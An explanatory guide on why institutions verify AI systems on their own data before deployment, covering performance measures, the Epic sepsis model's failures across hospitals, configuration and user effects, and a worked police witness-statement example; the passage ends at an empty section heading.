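# Verifying AI Systems Before Deployment: Why Institutions Test Again After the Build, and How

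## What is pre-deployment verification?

Pre-deployment verification is a check of the finished, configured system for one specific use, before its output affects anyone. It differs from build-time testing, which the developer normally does during development, on data the developer holds. This distinction is the basis for a rule in the College of Policing's *Validation and verification* (2025), guidance for police forces in England and Wales, that a force should test each machine-learning tool on the force's own data, "regardless of how much testing it has undergone before".

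The College repeats the point for bought-in systems in *Evolve* (2025), part of its official professional practice: "It is not sufficient to trust the data provided by the supplier." PROBabLE Futures' *LLM Evaluation* (2026), a British policy brief on large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) in policing, reports a workshop whose participants called data from real police record systems critical for testing. They warned that synthetic or overly "clean" data may miss what real records contain. Their warning rests on experience rather than measurement, but it explains why the College cares whose data a test uses.

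### The parties and the system

The supplier in the College's rule is a provider, an organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The police force is a deployer, an organisation that uses the system in its own work. One organisation can be both, as when a hospital builds a tool for its own wards. At least in Australia's federal government, a deployer that buys a system still has a duty to check it. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) makes government bodies that adopt it accountable for meeting it, whether they build a system themselves or pay someone else to.

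An AI system's configuration is the set of instructions, settings, connected data, tools and filters that shape the model's output. Facial recognition software, for example, compares two images and raises an alert when their similarity passes a threshold, which the user can set. Two police forces could buy identical software, choose different thresholds and end up with systems that make different mistakes. In *Introduction* (2025), the opening part of its professional practice, the College of Policing therefore asks forces to document the threshold and the reasons for it.

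A second check is most worthwhile for a consequential system, one whose output can materially affect a person's rights, safety, health, money or access to services. The College tells forces to apply its practice according to a technology's potential impact on individuals and communities, and says it does not want needless bureaucracy where that impact is minimal. Whether a system is consequential depends more on its use than on its software. For example, a language model that summarises staff meeting minutes becomes consequential when it is used to summarise the case file from which a prosecutor decides whether to charge someone.

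### Where each kind of testing falls in a system's life

The Digital Transformation Agency groups the stages of an AI system's life into discover (design, data, training and evaluation), operate (integration, deployment and monitoring) and retire (decommissioning). Build-time testing belongs to the discover stages. Developers commonly split their data into three parts: a training dataset to train the model, a validation dataset to compare candidate models, and a separate test dataset to measure the final model. The final measurement is fair in that the model was not trained on the test cases. But those cases often come from the same collection as the training data, so a good score mostly shows that the model works on more data of the same kind.

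The Digital Transformation Agency considers formal testing to start once the system has a fixed version and the results will inform a decision about putting it into production. A government body that has bought its system may need to install it and connect it to its own environment before formal testing can begin. The order of the stages then changes, with some integration coming before evaluation, because there is no finished system to test until the parts are connected.

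Boban's *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (2025), a framework for testers across the UK government, similarly separates a build phase, in which a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) may still change, from a use phase, in which the model works under real conditions. Pre-deployment verification happens between the two, after the weights are fixed and before anyone relies on the output. The College of Policing tells forces to lock a tool before any real-world test, because it could otherwise keep changing in ways that are hard to predict or test.

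A failed check can send a system back to its developers, and the changed version then needs testing again. Even after a system passes, it needs monitoring, because testing before deployment cannot fully anticipate what happens afterwards. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists shifting data, changing user behaviour and unforeseen uses among the reasons.

### Five points of comparison

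| | Build-time testing | Pre-deployment verification |
|---|---|---|
| What is under test? | Mainly the model | The whole configured system |
| Whose data? | The developer's | The deployer's own records and cases |
| Who tests? | Usually the developer | The deployer, or outsiders acting for it |
| Against which standard? | Technical targets and rival models | Fitness for this use, and the way people do the job now |
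| For which decision? | What to fix and which model to keep | Whether to deploy the system here |

Testing the model alone does not find failures that start elsewhere in the system. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* describes modern AI systems as pipelines that rarely consist of one model, so a failure may start in data collection or in the integration of the parts. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, sort the checks that the European Union's AI law calls for by their target: data, model, processes or final product. In one of their examples, a developer can test the model alone to see whether its confidence scores match its actual performance. But checking whether a human operator can take control at any time requires the assembled system and the people around it, because this check targets processes and the final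 product.

The Digital Transformation Agency wants formal test data to differ from development data, and testers to have some independence from developers. Where a tool's complexity or risk calls for outside expertise, the College of Policing suggests universities and research consultancies. The table is simplified here, because a government department that builds its own model does both kinds of testing itself. The two kinds then differ in what is tested, the data used and the decision the results inform, even though the testers have the same employer.

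The standard also changes. In *Embed* (2025), another part of its professional practice, the College asks for evidence that a tool is robust, accurate and effective for its intended purpose, and that it works better than existing approaches or gives the police a new capability. If a tool misses either condition, the project lead has to consider sending it back for redesign or stopping the project. For tools that write text, the College proposes a direct comparison with current practice, so a tool has to compare well with a person's work but does not have to be perfect. To test a tool that turns interview transcripts into witness statements, for example, the force gives the same transcripts to the tool and to a member of staff who routinely does this work. An expert then sees both versions in random order and picks the better one.

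According to *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026), today's evaluation methods grew out of system design and development. They help developers improve and compare models, but give limited insight to an organisation deciding whether and how to use one in its own setting. Pre-deployment verification helps that organisation make a go/no-go decision, in which a named person or body records that the system may go live, may go live under conditions, or may not go live. Boban has testers end their report by recommending one of much the same three outcomes. In a police force, the College requires sign-off from both the head of information security and the chief constable.

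### Verification and validation

Engineers have long distinguished verification from validation. In Barry Boehm's 1984 wording, still the best known, verification means asking "am I building the product right?" and validation means asking "am I building the right product?" (reproduced in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*). Under NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation*, engineers verify a product by showing that it meets every "shall" statement in its requirements, and validate it by showing that it achieves its intended purpose in its intended environment, under realistic or simulated conditions and with typical users in mind.

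A product can pass verification and still fail validation. For example, a tool might summarise police case files when one officer hands a case to another. The specification calls for a summary of at most 200 words within ten seconds, with no invented facts, and the tool meets every requirement. But it tends to leave out earlier threats against the victim, which the incoming officer needs to know first. Verification misses this problem because nobody wrote that need into the specification. NASA's *Product Validation* discusses real projects with this problem and recommends developing a solid "concept of operations" early, which is an account of how people will use the product. Without one, a project may face rework, compromise with its customers or cancellation.

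The split is harder to maintain for AI. Engineers can specify in advance what counts as correct for a bridge or a payroll program, but few people could write down every property of a good case summary. Developers often turn to machine learning because they can supply examples more easily than rules. Where no full specification of the expected output exists, the Digital Transformation Agency suggests comparing the system with a reference, such as manual processing or an earlier version. That comparison tests the system against its purpose as much as against any written requirement.

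The same terms also mean different things in different fields. The international standards body ISO defines both verification and validation as confirmation by objective evidence, but reserves validation for requirements that belong to "a specific intended use or application". The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, includes that definition of validation alongside one from a systems-engineering body, which defines it as checking that a system satisfies its specified requirements. Most engineers would call that verification. The College of Policing uses "formal verification" for laboratory tests on data the tool has not seen, while computer scientists usually use it to mean mathematical proof. The "validation dataset" on which developers compare candidate models is unrelated to validation in NASA's sense. Below, "pre-deployment verification" covers both of the engineers' questions,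 and "local validation" means testing a system on the deployer's own data and cases.

### The basic measures

Many consequential systems answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or a claim looks fraudulent. A few measures describe how often such answers are right. The College of Policing's *Precision and recall* (2025) introduces some of them with a tool that predicts which postcodes burglars will target. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a police force tries such a tool on old records for 100 postcodes, 10 of which had a burglary.

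| | Burglary | No burglary | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tool predicted a burglary | 8 true positives | 9 false positives | 17 |
| Tool predicted none | 2 false negatives | 81 true negatives | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Four measures come straight from the table:

- Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of burgled postcodes that the tool caught: 8 ÷ 10, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of unburgled postcodes that it correctly left alone: 81 ÷ 90, or 90%.
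- Positive predictive value, also known as precision, is the share of its alarms that were right: 8 ÷ 17, or 47%.
- Accuracy is the share of all its answers that were right: (8 + 81) ÷ 100, or 89%.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a tool ranks cases. Most tools first give each case a score, then use a threshold to turn the score into a yes or a no. A lower threshold catches more burglaries but raises more false alarms, so sensitivity goes up while specificity goes down. The curve plots this trade-off across all thresholds, and the area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen burgled postcode has a higher score than a randomly chosen unburgled one, counting a tie as half. The table holds 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs. If the tool gives only a yes or a no, the burgled postcode ranks higher in 8 × 81 = 648 of them and ties in 234, so the AUC is (648 + 117) ÷ 900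 = 0.85. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1. Because AUC measures only ranking, a tool with an excellent AUC will still perform badly if someone configures it with the wrong threshold.

Accuracy is a poor summary of a tool's performance when the event it predicts is rare. A rule that always predicts "no burglary" would be right for 90 postcodes out of 100, so its accuracy would be 90%, one percentage point higher than the tool's, even though it would never find a burglary. If only one postcode in 100 had a burglary, the same rule would be 99% accurate. The College of Policing therefore tells forces not to use accuracy for prediction and classification tools, especially where a missed case does severe harm.

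Positive predictive value also depends on how common the event is. If a force uses the same tool, with the same sensitivity and specificity, in a quieter district where 10 postcodes in 1,000 have a burglary, the tool catches 8 of the 10 but raises 99 false alarms among the other 990. Its positive predictive value falls from 47% to about 7%. A provider can report the 47% in good faith, but the force in the quieter district would be wrong to expect it, and this arithmetic alone is enough to justify the own-data rule.

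The College also offers a single score that combines precision and recall. It is twice their product divided by their sum, which comes to 0.59 for this tool. The score gives the two measures equal weight, so it fits poorly with the College's advice to weigh the harm of each kind of error in the place where the tool will be used. Sending anti-burglary leaflets to one postcode too many does very little harm, and a force could tolerate nine such false alarms. But if the tool were predicting which victims of domestic abuse faced an attempt on their lives, missing two in ten would be very hard to accept.

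## Why do systems that passed their builders' tests fail in use?

An honestly reported test score can still mislead a buyer, as with the burglary tool in the quieter district, where burglaries were rarer. Systems also fail because the people or definitions they are used with differ from those in the test, because models with equal scores differ in ways the test didn't reveal, because the deployer configures them differently, because test answers leaked into training, and because of what users do with the output.

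### Different patients and different definitions

Dataset shift is a difference between the data that developers used to build a system and the data it receives in use. The mix of cases may change, for example when a cancer hospital adopts a tool developed on general wards. The event the system predicts may become more or less common. The same input may also come to mean something else, as when a laboratory changes its test. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of medical AI after development and found examples of all three, and errors linked to the make of scanner. One monitored tool in the review stayed stable while conditions around it changed, so shift does not always do harm.

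One well-known failure involved a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, built the model, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on close to 40,000 stays at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

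Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. With the alert threshold at 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Of the patients with alerts, 12% had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight of them to find one case.

Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more patients, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before going live. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The low threshold could explain some of the false alarms, but with a higher one the model would have missed even more cases of sepsis. The choice of threshold also can't explain the low AUC, which measures performance across all thresholds.

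Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to how Epic had defined sepsis, so differences between patients may not be the main cause. Epic's developers identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded scores generated after a clinician had acted. Singh thought Epic's analysis addressed a less useful question, but he did not think it was wrong.

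Comparing the same model across hospitals gives better evidence about patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes one such comparison, covering more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from the other problems of very sick patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across several validations.

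Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. But the sites still needed different thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37, so neither could safely have used the other's setting.

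These results have two limitations. All four health systems had first fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on their own past patients, so the study does not show how well it works without that step. The new version was also in use during the study, so its alerts could have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that then counted as signs of sepsis. This would make the model look more accurate than it was, although sepsis rates did not change after it went live.

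A model's measured performance depends on how the outcome is defined, even when the patients and scores are the same. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, without showing its scores to clinicians. They evaluated its predictions for 198,494 encounters against three established definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition US hospitals use for quality reporting, 0.89 under the one most common in research and 0.85 under the one for public health surveillance, so a provider could truthfully advertise any of the three figures.

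### Rarer events and more false alarms

A short calculation shows the effect of a base rate, which is how common an event is. Suppose a medical tool has the same 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity as the burglary tool. It then raises an alarm for 80% of people with the condition and 10% of people without it, so an alarm multiplies the odds that a person has the condition by eight.

At a prevalence of 20%, the odds before the alarm are 1 to 4. The alarm raises them to 8 to 4, which is a probability of 67%. At a prevalence of 2%, the odds start at 1 to 49 and rise only to 8 to 49, or 14%. The same results in numbers of people look like this:

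| Per 1,000 people tested | 20% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---:|---:|
| People with the condition | 200 | 20 |
| True alarms | 160 | 16 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 14% |

The condition a model is meant to detect can easily be more common in the developer's test data than among the patients it will be used on. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that looks for structural heart disease in electrocardiograms, which are cheap and common. Developers can only check its answers for patients who also had an echocardiogram, an expensive scan. Doctors order that scan when they have some reason to, so heart disease is probably more common among these patients than among others who had an electrocardiogram. If a hospital then runs the model on everyone who has an electrocardiogram, it should expect a larger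 share of the model's alarms to be false than the developer found.

Dutta and colleagues found much the same pattern as in the table. Under the research definition, 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis. At a threshold that balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82.4% of sepsis cases but raised false alarms for 19.3% of the other encounters, so only 11.4% of its alarms were correct.

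Sensitivity and specificity can also change from site to site, so a deployer can't reliably calculate what share of alarms will be right from the provider's figures and its own base rate. In the study by Wong and colleagues, sepsis affected 4.1% of the analysed encounters at Michigan and 1.8% at MetroHealth in Cleveland. With sensitivity set to 60% at both, 20% of MetroHealth's alarms were right, against 13% of Michigan's, even though sepsis was less common at MetroHealth. This was because specificity was 96% at MetroHealth and 83% at Michigan. With Michigan's specificity, only about 6% of MetroHealth's alarms would have been right. A deployer therefore has to measure the error rates on its own cases.

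### Equal test scores, different models

Training a model involves chance, because the weights usually start as random numbers and the training examples are often in random order. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on the developer's test. The developer gets one of these models by chance, and if they differ in ways that matter in use, the test will not show it.

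D'Amour and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten copies on the same data with the same code, changing only the random starting values for the last stage of training. When they tested the copies on images from a type of camera absent from the training data, the AUCs varied more from copy to copy than on the standard test. Two copies gave about equally trustworthy risk estimates on the four familiar cameras but differed clearly on the new one. Some extra variation was expected because the new camera provided only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical test suggested that sample size did not fully explain it.

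The effect was larger for some other tasks. Fifty copies of a general image classifier all scored about 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. D'Amour and colleagues also trained 100 copies of a language model to judge how similar two sentences are. All had nearly the same accuracy, but some relied much more than others on stereotypes about which jobs women do.

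Underspecification, unlike dataset shift, can affect copies of the same model differently. If the new camera were the only problem, all ten copies should have got worse by about the same amount, and a hospital could have tested any one of them to learn what to expect from the rest. Because the copies differed, a test result applies only to the copy tested. If a provider retrains its model, even on the same data, the earlier test does not cover the new version.

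These models are small and old by today's standards, but fine-tuned language models have a similar problem. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports on models fine-tuned five times on the same data with different random seeds. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model could score 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed. Randomness in how the models write their answers added to the spread.

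Even without a new camera or a new hospital, chance can affect what a system decides about a person. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) trained 500 models of similar accuracy on records of whether criminal defendants reoffended. The models disagreed on about 48% of the people. An exhaustive search found more than two million such models, which disagreed on 52%. These figures include every case where even one model differed from the rest, so many of the cases may not have been close calls. Frohnapfel and colleagues therefore also propose a "conflict ratio" for each person, which is the share of models in the minority, from 0 when all models agree to 0.5 when they split evenly. A provider could give this number to deployers, who could then send cases with high ratios to a human.

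### The same model, set up differently

Configuration can change a language model's results, just as the threshold changes the results of facial recognition software. Yorke (2026) measured this in *Beyond accuracy* using GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and has since replaced with stronger models. The model assigned one of 21 policy topics to each of 1,200 questions that members of Parliament had asked the British prime minister between 1997 and 2008. Human coders had already labelled the questions, so Yorke could count how often the model's labels matched theirs.

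Yorke compared eight configurations that a public body might reasonably choose. The default gave the model full descriptions of the topics, a coding rule and six worked examples. Of the other seven, one left out the examples, one left out both the examples and the rule, two asked in different ways for reasoning before the answer, one mentioned the historical period, one mentioned the speaker's party, and one let the model answer in free text.

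Accuracy varied little across configurations, from 68.2% to 70.3%, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But 24.3% of the questions received different labels under different configurations. For 17.9% of the questions, the label matched the human one under some configurations but not others.

Some of this variation was noise, since any two runs disagreed on 2.78% of labels on average when Yorke repeated the default configuration five times. The other seven configurations each disagreed with the default on 5.0% to 11.6% of labels. Agreement did not guarantee correctness, since all eight configurations gave 191 questions the same label when the human coders had chosen another. If a tester kept only the questions on which all eight agreed, the default's reported accuracy would rise from 69.6% to 79.0% without any improvement in the answers.

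The biggest differences appeared when Yorke tried a hypothetical rule that would send an answer to a person whenever a confidence score taken from the model's output was below 0.99. Depending on the configuration, the rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of the outputs. Under the default, it flagged 36.0%, and the answers it didn't flag were 83.6% accurate. Under a configuration with step-by-step reasoning, it flagged 0.9%, and the rest were 68.7% accurate, hardly better than the 68.5% for all answers. A department that tested the rule under the default and later switched to step-by-step reasoning would have lost nearly all of its human review, while overall accuracy fell by only about one percentage point.

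Whether such differences matter depends on the use. The same five topics were the most common under all eight configurations, so a reader who wanted a rough picture of Parliament's concerns would have got the same one each time. But International Affairs overtook Government Operations as the largest topic under three of the configurations.

Yorke's experiment is limited to one task and one model, and the labels survived for only eight of the 17 configurations originally run. The repeat runs took place about five months after the main experiment, and OpenAI may have changed the model in between, which could distort the comparison with 2.78%. The human labels are judgements, and many questions touch on more than one topic. The review result is the least certain, because the score may come from a point in the output before the final answer. In that case, the 0.9% may reflect how Yorke extracted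 the score rather than the model's confidence. No real reviewers took part, and Yorke did not study effects on actual decisions.

### Test answers that leak into training

Test contamination occurs when test cases, or close copies of them, get into the training data, so a model can score well through memorization. For example, a developer who splits a hospital's scans at random may put one scan of a patient in the training set and another of the same patient in the test set. Language models are especially prone to contamination because developers train them on huge amounts of text from the web, where many public tests appear with their answers.

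A deployer's own unpublished records avoid most of this problem, as long as the provider has not received them for training. Separating the training and test data by date also helps. Dutta and colleagues trained their local version of the sepsis model on patients from early 2023 and tested it on patients from 2024, with no patient in both groups.

Answers can also leak through a model's inputs. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer model that relied heavily on ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted the answer well in the developer's photographs because a doctor had already judged those lesions suspicious. They would be missing in use, when the model is supposed to help with that judgement.

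The first Epic sepsis model had a similar weakness. It used antibiotics as a predictor, which Wong and colleagues list among the possible reasons for its poor results elsewhere. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis, so some predictions counted as correct could merely reflect the doctor's suspicion.

The second version seems less dependent on such clues, though the evidence is mixed. When Wong and colleagues required the model to predict sepsis before the first sign that staff suspected it, its AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC did not fall when Dutta and colleagues kept only predictions made before any order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. But it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only predictions made before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors use to judge how severe sepsis is. That drop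 is hard to interpret because a separate summary of precision and recall improved at the same time.

### What people do with the output

Many consequential systems advise people, who then make the decision. A developer who tests only the model will not notice if the people and the model work badly together.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports a randomised trial with 1,298 participants and ten medical scenarios. Some participants had help from one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used any source they liked. On their own, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than the control group. Neither standard medical benchmarks nor tests with simulated patients predicted these failures. The three models are now old, and newer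 ones may be better at drawing the relevant facts out of a patient, but only a test with people could confirm that.

Other users have done much better. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a smaller trial, with 68 participants, in which students with access to a language model named the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for students without one. Medical students may know better which symptoms to mention and which answers to doubt. The two trials differ in many other ways, so they do not prove that medical training made the difference, but they are a good reason to test a system with the people who will use it.

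Professionals can also trust a system too much, which is called automation bias. El Arab and colleagues found one probable case in a monitoring study. In another study they reviewed, people reading brain scans did better on average with a language model, but it also led them to wrongly change some decisions.

The opposite problem is ignoring the system, which frequent false alarms encourage. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. A hospital can reduce interruptions by silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one, but Wong and colleagues point out that this does not make the alerts more accurate.

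### Would better build-time tests make the second check needless?

Developers could prevent some of these failures themselves, and finding problems earlier is usually cheaper. Joshi and colleagues want developers to compare their data with the intended patients before any test in a hospital. They mention a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants that performed worse in a silent trial, partly because the infants' ages differed from those in the original data. Comparing the two populations beforehand could have saved time and resources.

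The second Epic model also supports this view. It did better than the first at all four health systems, and Epic had measured its AUC at 0.83 to 0.86, close to the 0.82 to 0.92 that Wong and colleagues later found. But a hospital that relied on Epic's figure still would not have known which threshold to use or how many of the model's alerts would be false.

How much build-time tests can do depends on the cause:

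| Cause of failure | What better build-time tests can do | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Different people or definitions | Cover more sites and several definitions | Sites for which the developer has no data |
| Different base rate | Show results for a range of base rates | The deployer's base rate, and its error rates |
| Underspecification | Train several copies and put each through harder tests | Conditions that nobody thought to test |
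| Configuration | Try many instructions and thresholds | The settings that the deployer chooses |
| Leaked answers | Separate data by patient and date, and remove inputs that reveal the answer | Little, if the developer does this carefully |
| Users | Run trials with people like the intended users | The deployer's own staff, workload and routines |

Developers can come closer to eliminating leaked answers than any other cause, because the fault is in the test itself. But a deployer that buys a language model usually cannot inspect the training data, so testing the model on the deployer's own unpublished cases is the more practical way to find out whether the provider's score was inflated.

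Underspecification is harder to deal with in advance. D'Amour and colleagues found that a model's result on one difficult test was usually a poor guide to its result on another, so a developer would have to think of each unusual condition, such as a new camera or a new spelling mistake, separately. A deployer that tests on its own cases does not have to, because conditions that are common in its work will turn up in the sample, though rare ones may still be missing.

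The objection is weakest for base rates, configurations and users. Epic said in its reply to the Michigan researchers that each health system needs to set its own thresholds. A developer cannot test the deployer's settings with the deployer's cases and staff until the deployer has chosen those settings, and such a test is pre-deployment verification, whoever runs it. The second Epic model's success is consistent with this, because all four health systems had fine-tuned it on their own patients before it went live.

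Better build-time tests can still reduce how much a hospital has to test again. If a provider has already tested at many similar hospitals and kept its training and test data apart, a new hospital can concentrate on its own error rates, its threshold and how its staff respond to alerts. The case for relying on build-time tests is strongest when a hospital builds a tool for its own wards, because the developers can test on the right patients from the start. The hospital then only has to check the finished configuration, on recent cases and with the staff who will use it.

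## What does an institution check before going live?

Hertfordshire Constabulary, an English police force, has piloted a tool called ADA that drafts witness statements from video interviews with victims of domestic abuse. ADA transcribes the audio and drafts a statement in two or three minutes. The officer corrects the draft, and the witness reads and signs it. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025) studied ADA's first version in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement*. They concluded that the pilot had not yet proved the concept, but saw a case for testing a second version. Some other forces seem to have moved faster. VinciWorks, a compliance training company, reports that the national centre for AI in policing told some forces to halt similar tools until they had assessed them properly.

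The stages of the check come from the UK's cross-government AI Testing Framework, which Boban set out in *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*. The framework grew out of a workshop of government testers in March 2025, according to *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), a post from the government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO). The framework's seven stages are planning, data preparation, model development, validation and verification, operational readiness, deployment, and monitoring. A force that buys a finished tool leaves most of the data preparation and model development to the provider.

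Boban also sorts the tests into nine modules, from which a team chooses according to the type of system and its risk. For the witness-statement tool, they might look like this:

| Module | What the force would check |
|---|---|
| Data and input validation | Transcripts are complete and name the right speaker |
| Functionality | Statements match what the witness said |
| Bias and fairness | Serious errors are not concentrated in some groups of witnesses |
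| Explainability and transparency | Officers can trace each sentence back to the interview |
| Robustness and adversarial testing | The tool copes with garbled input and attempts to manipulate it |
| Performance and efficiency | Drafts arrive quickly, even on a busy night |
| System and integration | Each draft reaches the right case file |
| User acceptance and ethical review | Officers can work with the tool, and the ethics body has reviewed it |
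| Continuous monitoring and improvement | Someone will notice if quality drops after launch |

### The intended use and the harm of each error

The police force first writes down who will use the tool, on which cases, and what will happen to the output. It might write, "Officers may use the tool to draft statements from recorded interviews with adult witnesses to theft. An officer checks each draft against the recording before the witness signs it." This description determines which cases belong in the test and rules out uses that the test will not cover, such as interviews with children.

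Choosing which cases to start with involves a trade-off. *Don't Let AI Do the Policing* (Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the PROBabLE Futures workshop on policing, where participants wanted forces to begin with less sensitive crimes, such as shoplifting, and move on to sexual offences later. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird expected ADA to work better on simpler cases than on domestic abuse, where witnesses often mention many people, places and incidents. But they noted that ADA might help less with simpler cases, because a plain template could work almost as well.

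The force then lists the errors the tool could make and how much harm each would do. One workshop participant said the 5% missing from a 95% accurate transcript could include a confession, while an 80% accurate one might lack only "ums and ahs". In the Hertfordshire pilot, ADA gave one person an average height and brown hair, though the witness had described neither, and added a time of day that nobody had mentioned. It also attributed the word "insidious" to a witness who had not said it. Officers worried about such wording because a witness who speaks differently in court may seem less believable.

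The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) ranks risks by multiplying two scores from 1 to 5, one for likelihood and one for impact. American spelling, which ADA often used, might score 5 for likelihood and 1 for impact. Naming the wrong person as the attacker might score 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, so the two risks would rank equally. But a likelihood of 1 covers anything below 5%, and even at 1%, the tool would name the wrong attacker in ten of every 1,000 statements. The toolkit lets teams weight the scores, and a force would do well to set separate limits for the most harmful errors, whatever their total.

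### Acceptance criteria and a comparator

An acceptance criterion is a result, set before testing, that the system must reach to be approved. If the force sets the criterion after seeing the results, it will be tempted to accept whatever the system achieved. Ogbonna and colleagues recommend agreeing on the criteria while designing or buying the system.

Criteria for a language model have to allow for varied wording. FINOS's *System Acceptance Testing*, guidance from an open-source foundation for the finance industry, recommends checking whether a response contains or excludes particular information, because expecting an exact match is unrealistic. It also accepts pass rates below 100%. For a witness statement, the tester can list the facts that must appear, such as the date, the place and who did what, and count any claims the interview does not support.

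CDDO's *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), a reference model for the UK public sector, gives official default values and defines four risk tiers. The highest tier covers decisions with legal or safety consequences and services for vulnerable people, so statements from abuse victims would plausibly belong there. Its defaults are at least 95% accuracy, a gap of at most three percentage points between protected groups, and at most 1% unsupported claims.

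The force still has to decide whether the 1% limit applies to claims or to whole statements. Suppose a statement contains 50 factual claims and each has a 1% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 are supported is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61%, so roughly four statements in ten would contain at least one unsupported claim. Applying the limit to statements would be far stricter, because only one statement in a hundred could contain an unsupported claim.

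The usual comparator is current practice, which here means statements written by officers, but officers differ. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird found that ADA did not match the average standard of the officers' statements in their comparison. Experienced writers gained little from it, while an officer with dyslexia reported "huge" time savings. The fairest comparison is therefore with the officers who would use the tool. It should also cover the whole process, comparing a draft plus an officer's corrections with a statement that an officer wrote unaided.

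The force might end up with criteria like these:

- No test draft names the wrong person as the attacker.
- After correction, at most 1% of statements contain a serious invention or omission.
- Experts rate corrected drafts at least as highly as officers' own statements.
- The share of uncorrected drafts with a serious error differs by at most three percentage points between groups of witnesses.
- Drafting and correcting together take no longer than writing unaided.

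The limit of 1% would require a large test, because a small one can easily miss rare errors.

### A locked version

The College of Policing requires police forces to lock a tool before real-world testing, but this only helps if the force knows exactly what it has locked. For a bought tool, the force should record the versions of the transcription software and the language model, the instructions to the model, the statement template, the filters and settings, and any connected data. Yorke's experiment with parliamentary questions showed that changing only the instructions can alter many answers while overall accuracy stays about the same.

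The force also needs to know whether the tool learns during use. The Digital Transformation Agency warns that such a system can change its behaviour without a formal update, and wants the supplier or development team to say whether the tool learns in this way. If it does, the force could ask the supplier to switch this learning off, at least for the test.

After a version is locked, the College of Policing lets developers work on a new one in the background, provided the force tests that version too. Hertfordshire's experience shows why the new test should repeat the old cases. Anathem, ADA's developer, quickly fixed several early problems, but traced later errors to the code changes behind those fixes. Engineers use the term regression testing for repeating earlier tests after a change. The Digital Transformation Agency suggests one form of it, running the old and new versions on the same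 historical data and comparing the results.

However, test cases can become less useful when they are reused. If the supplier adjusts the tool until it does well on 50 particular interviews, it may still do poorly on the next 50. InfoGovANZ's *AI Testing Plan Template* (2025) therefore has testers keep separate, unseen data for final acceptance.

### Tests on the force's own cases

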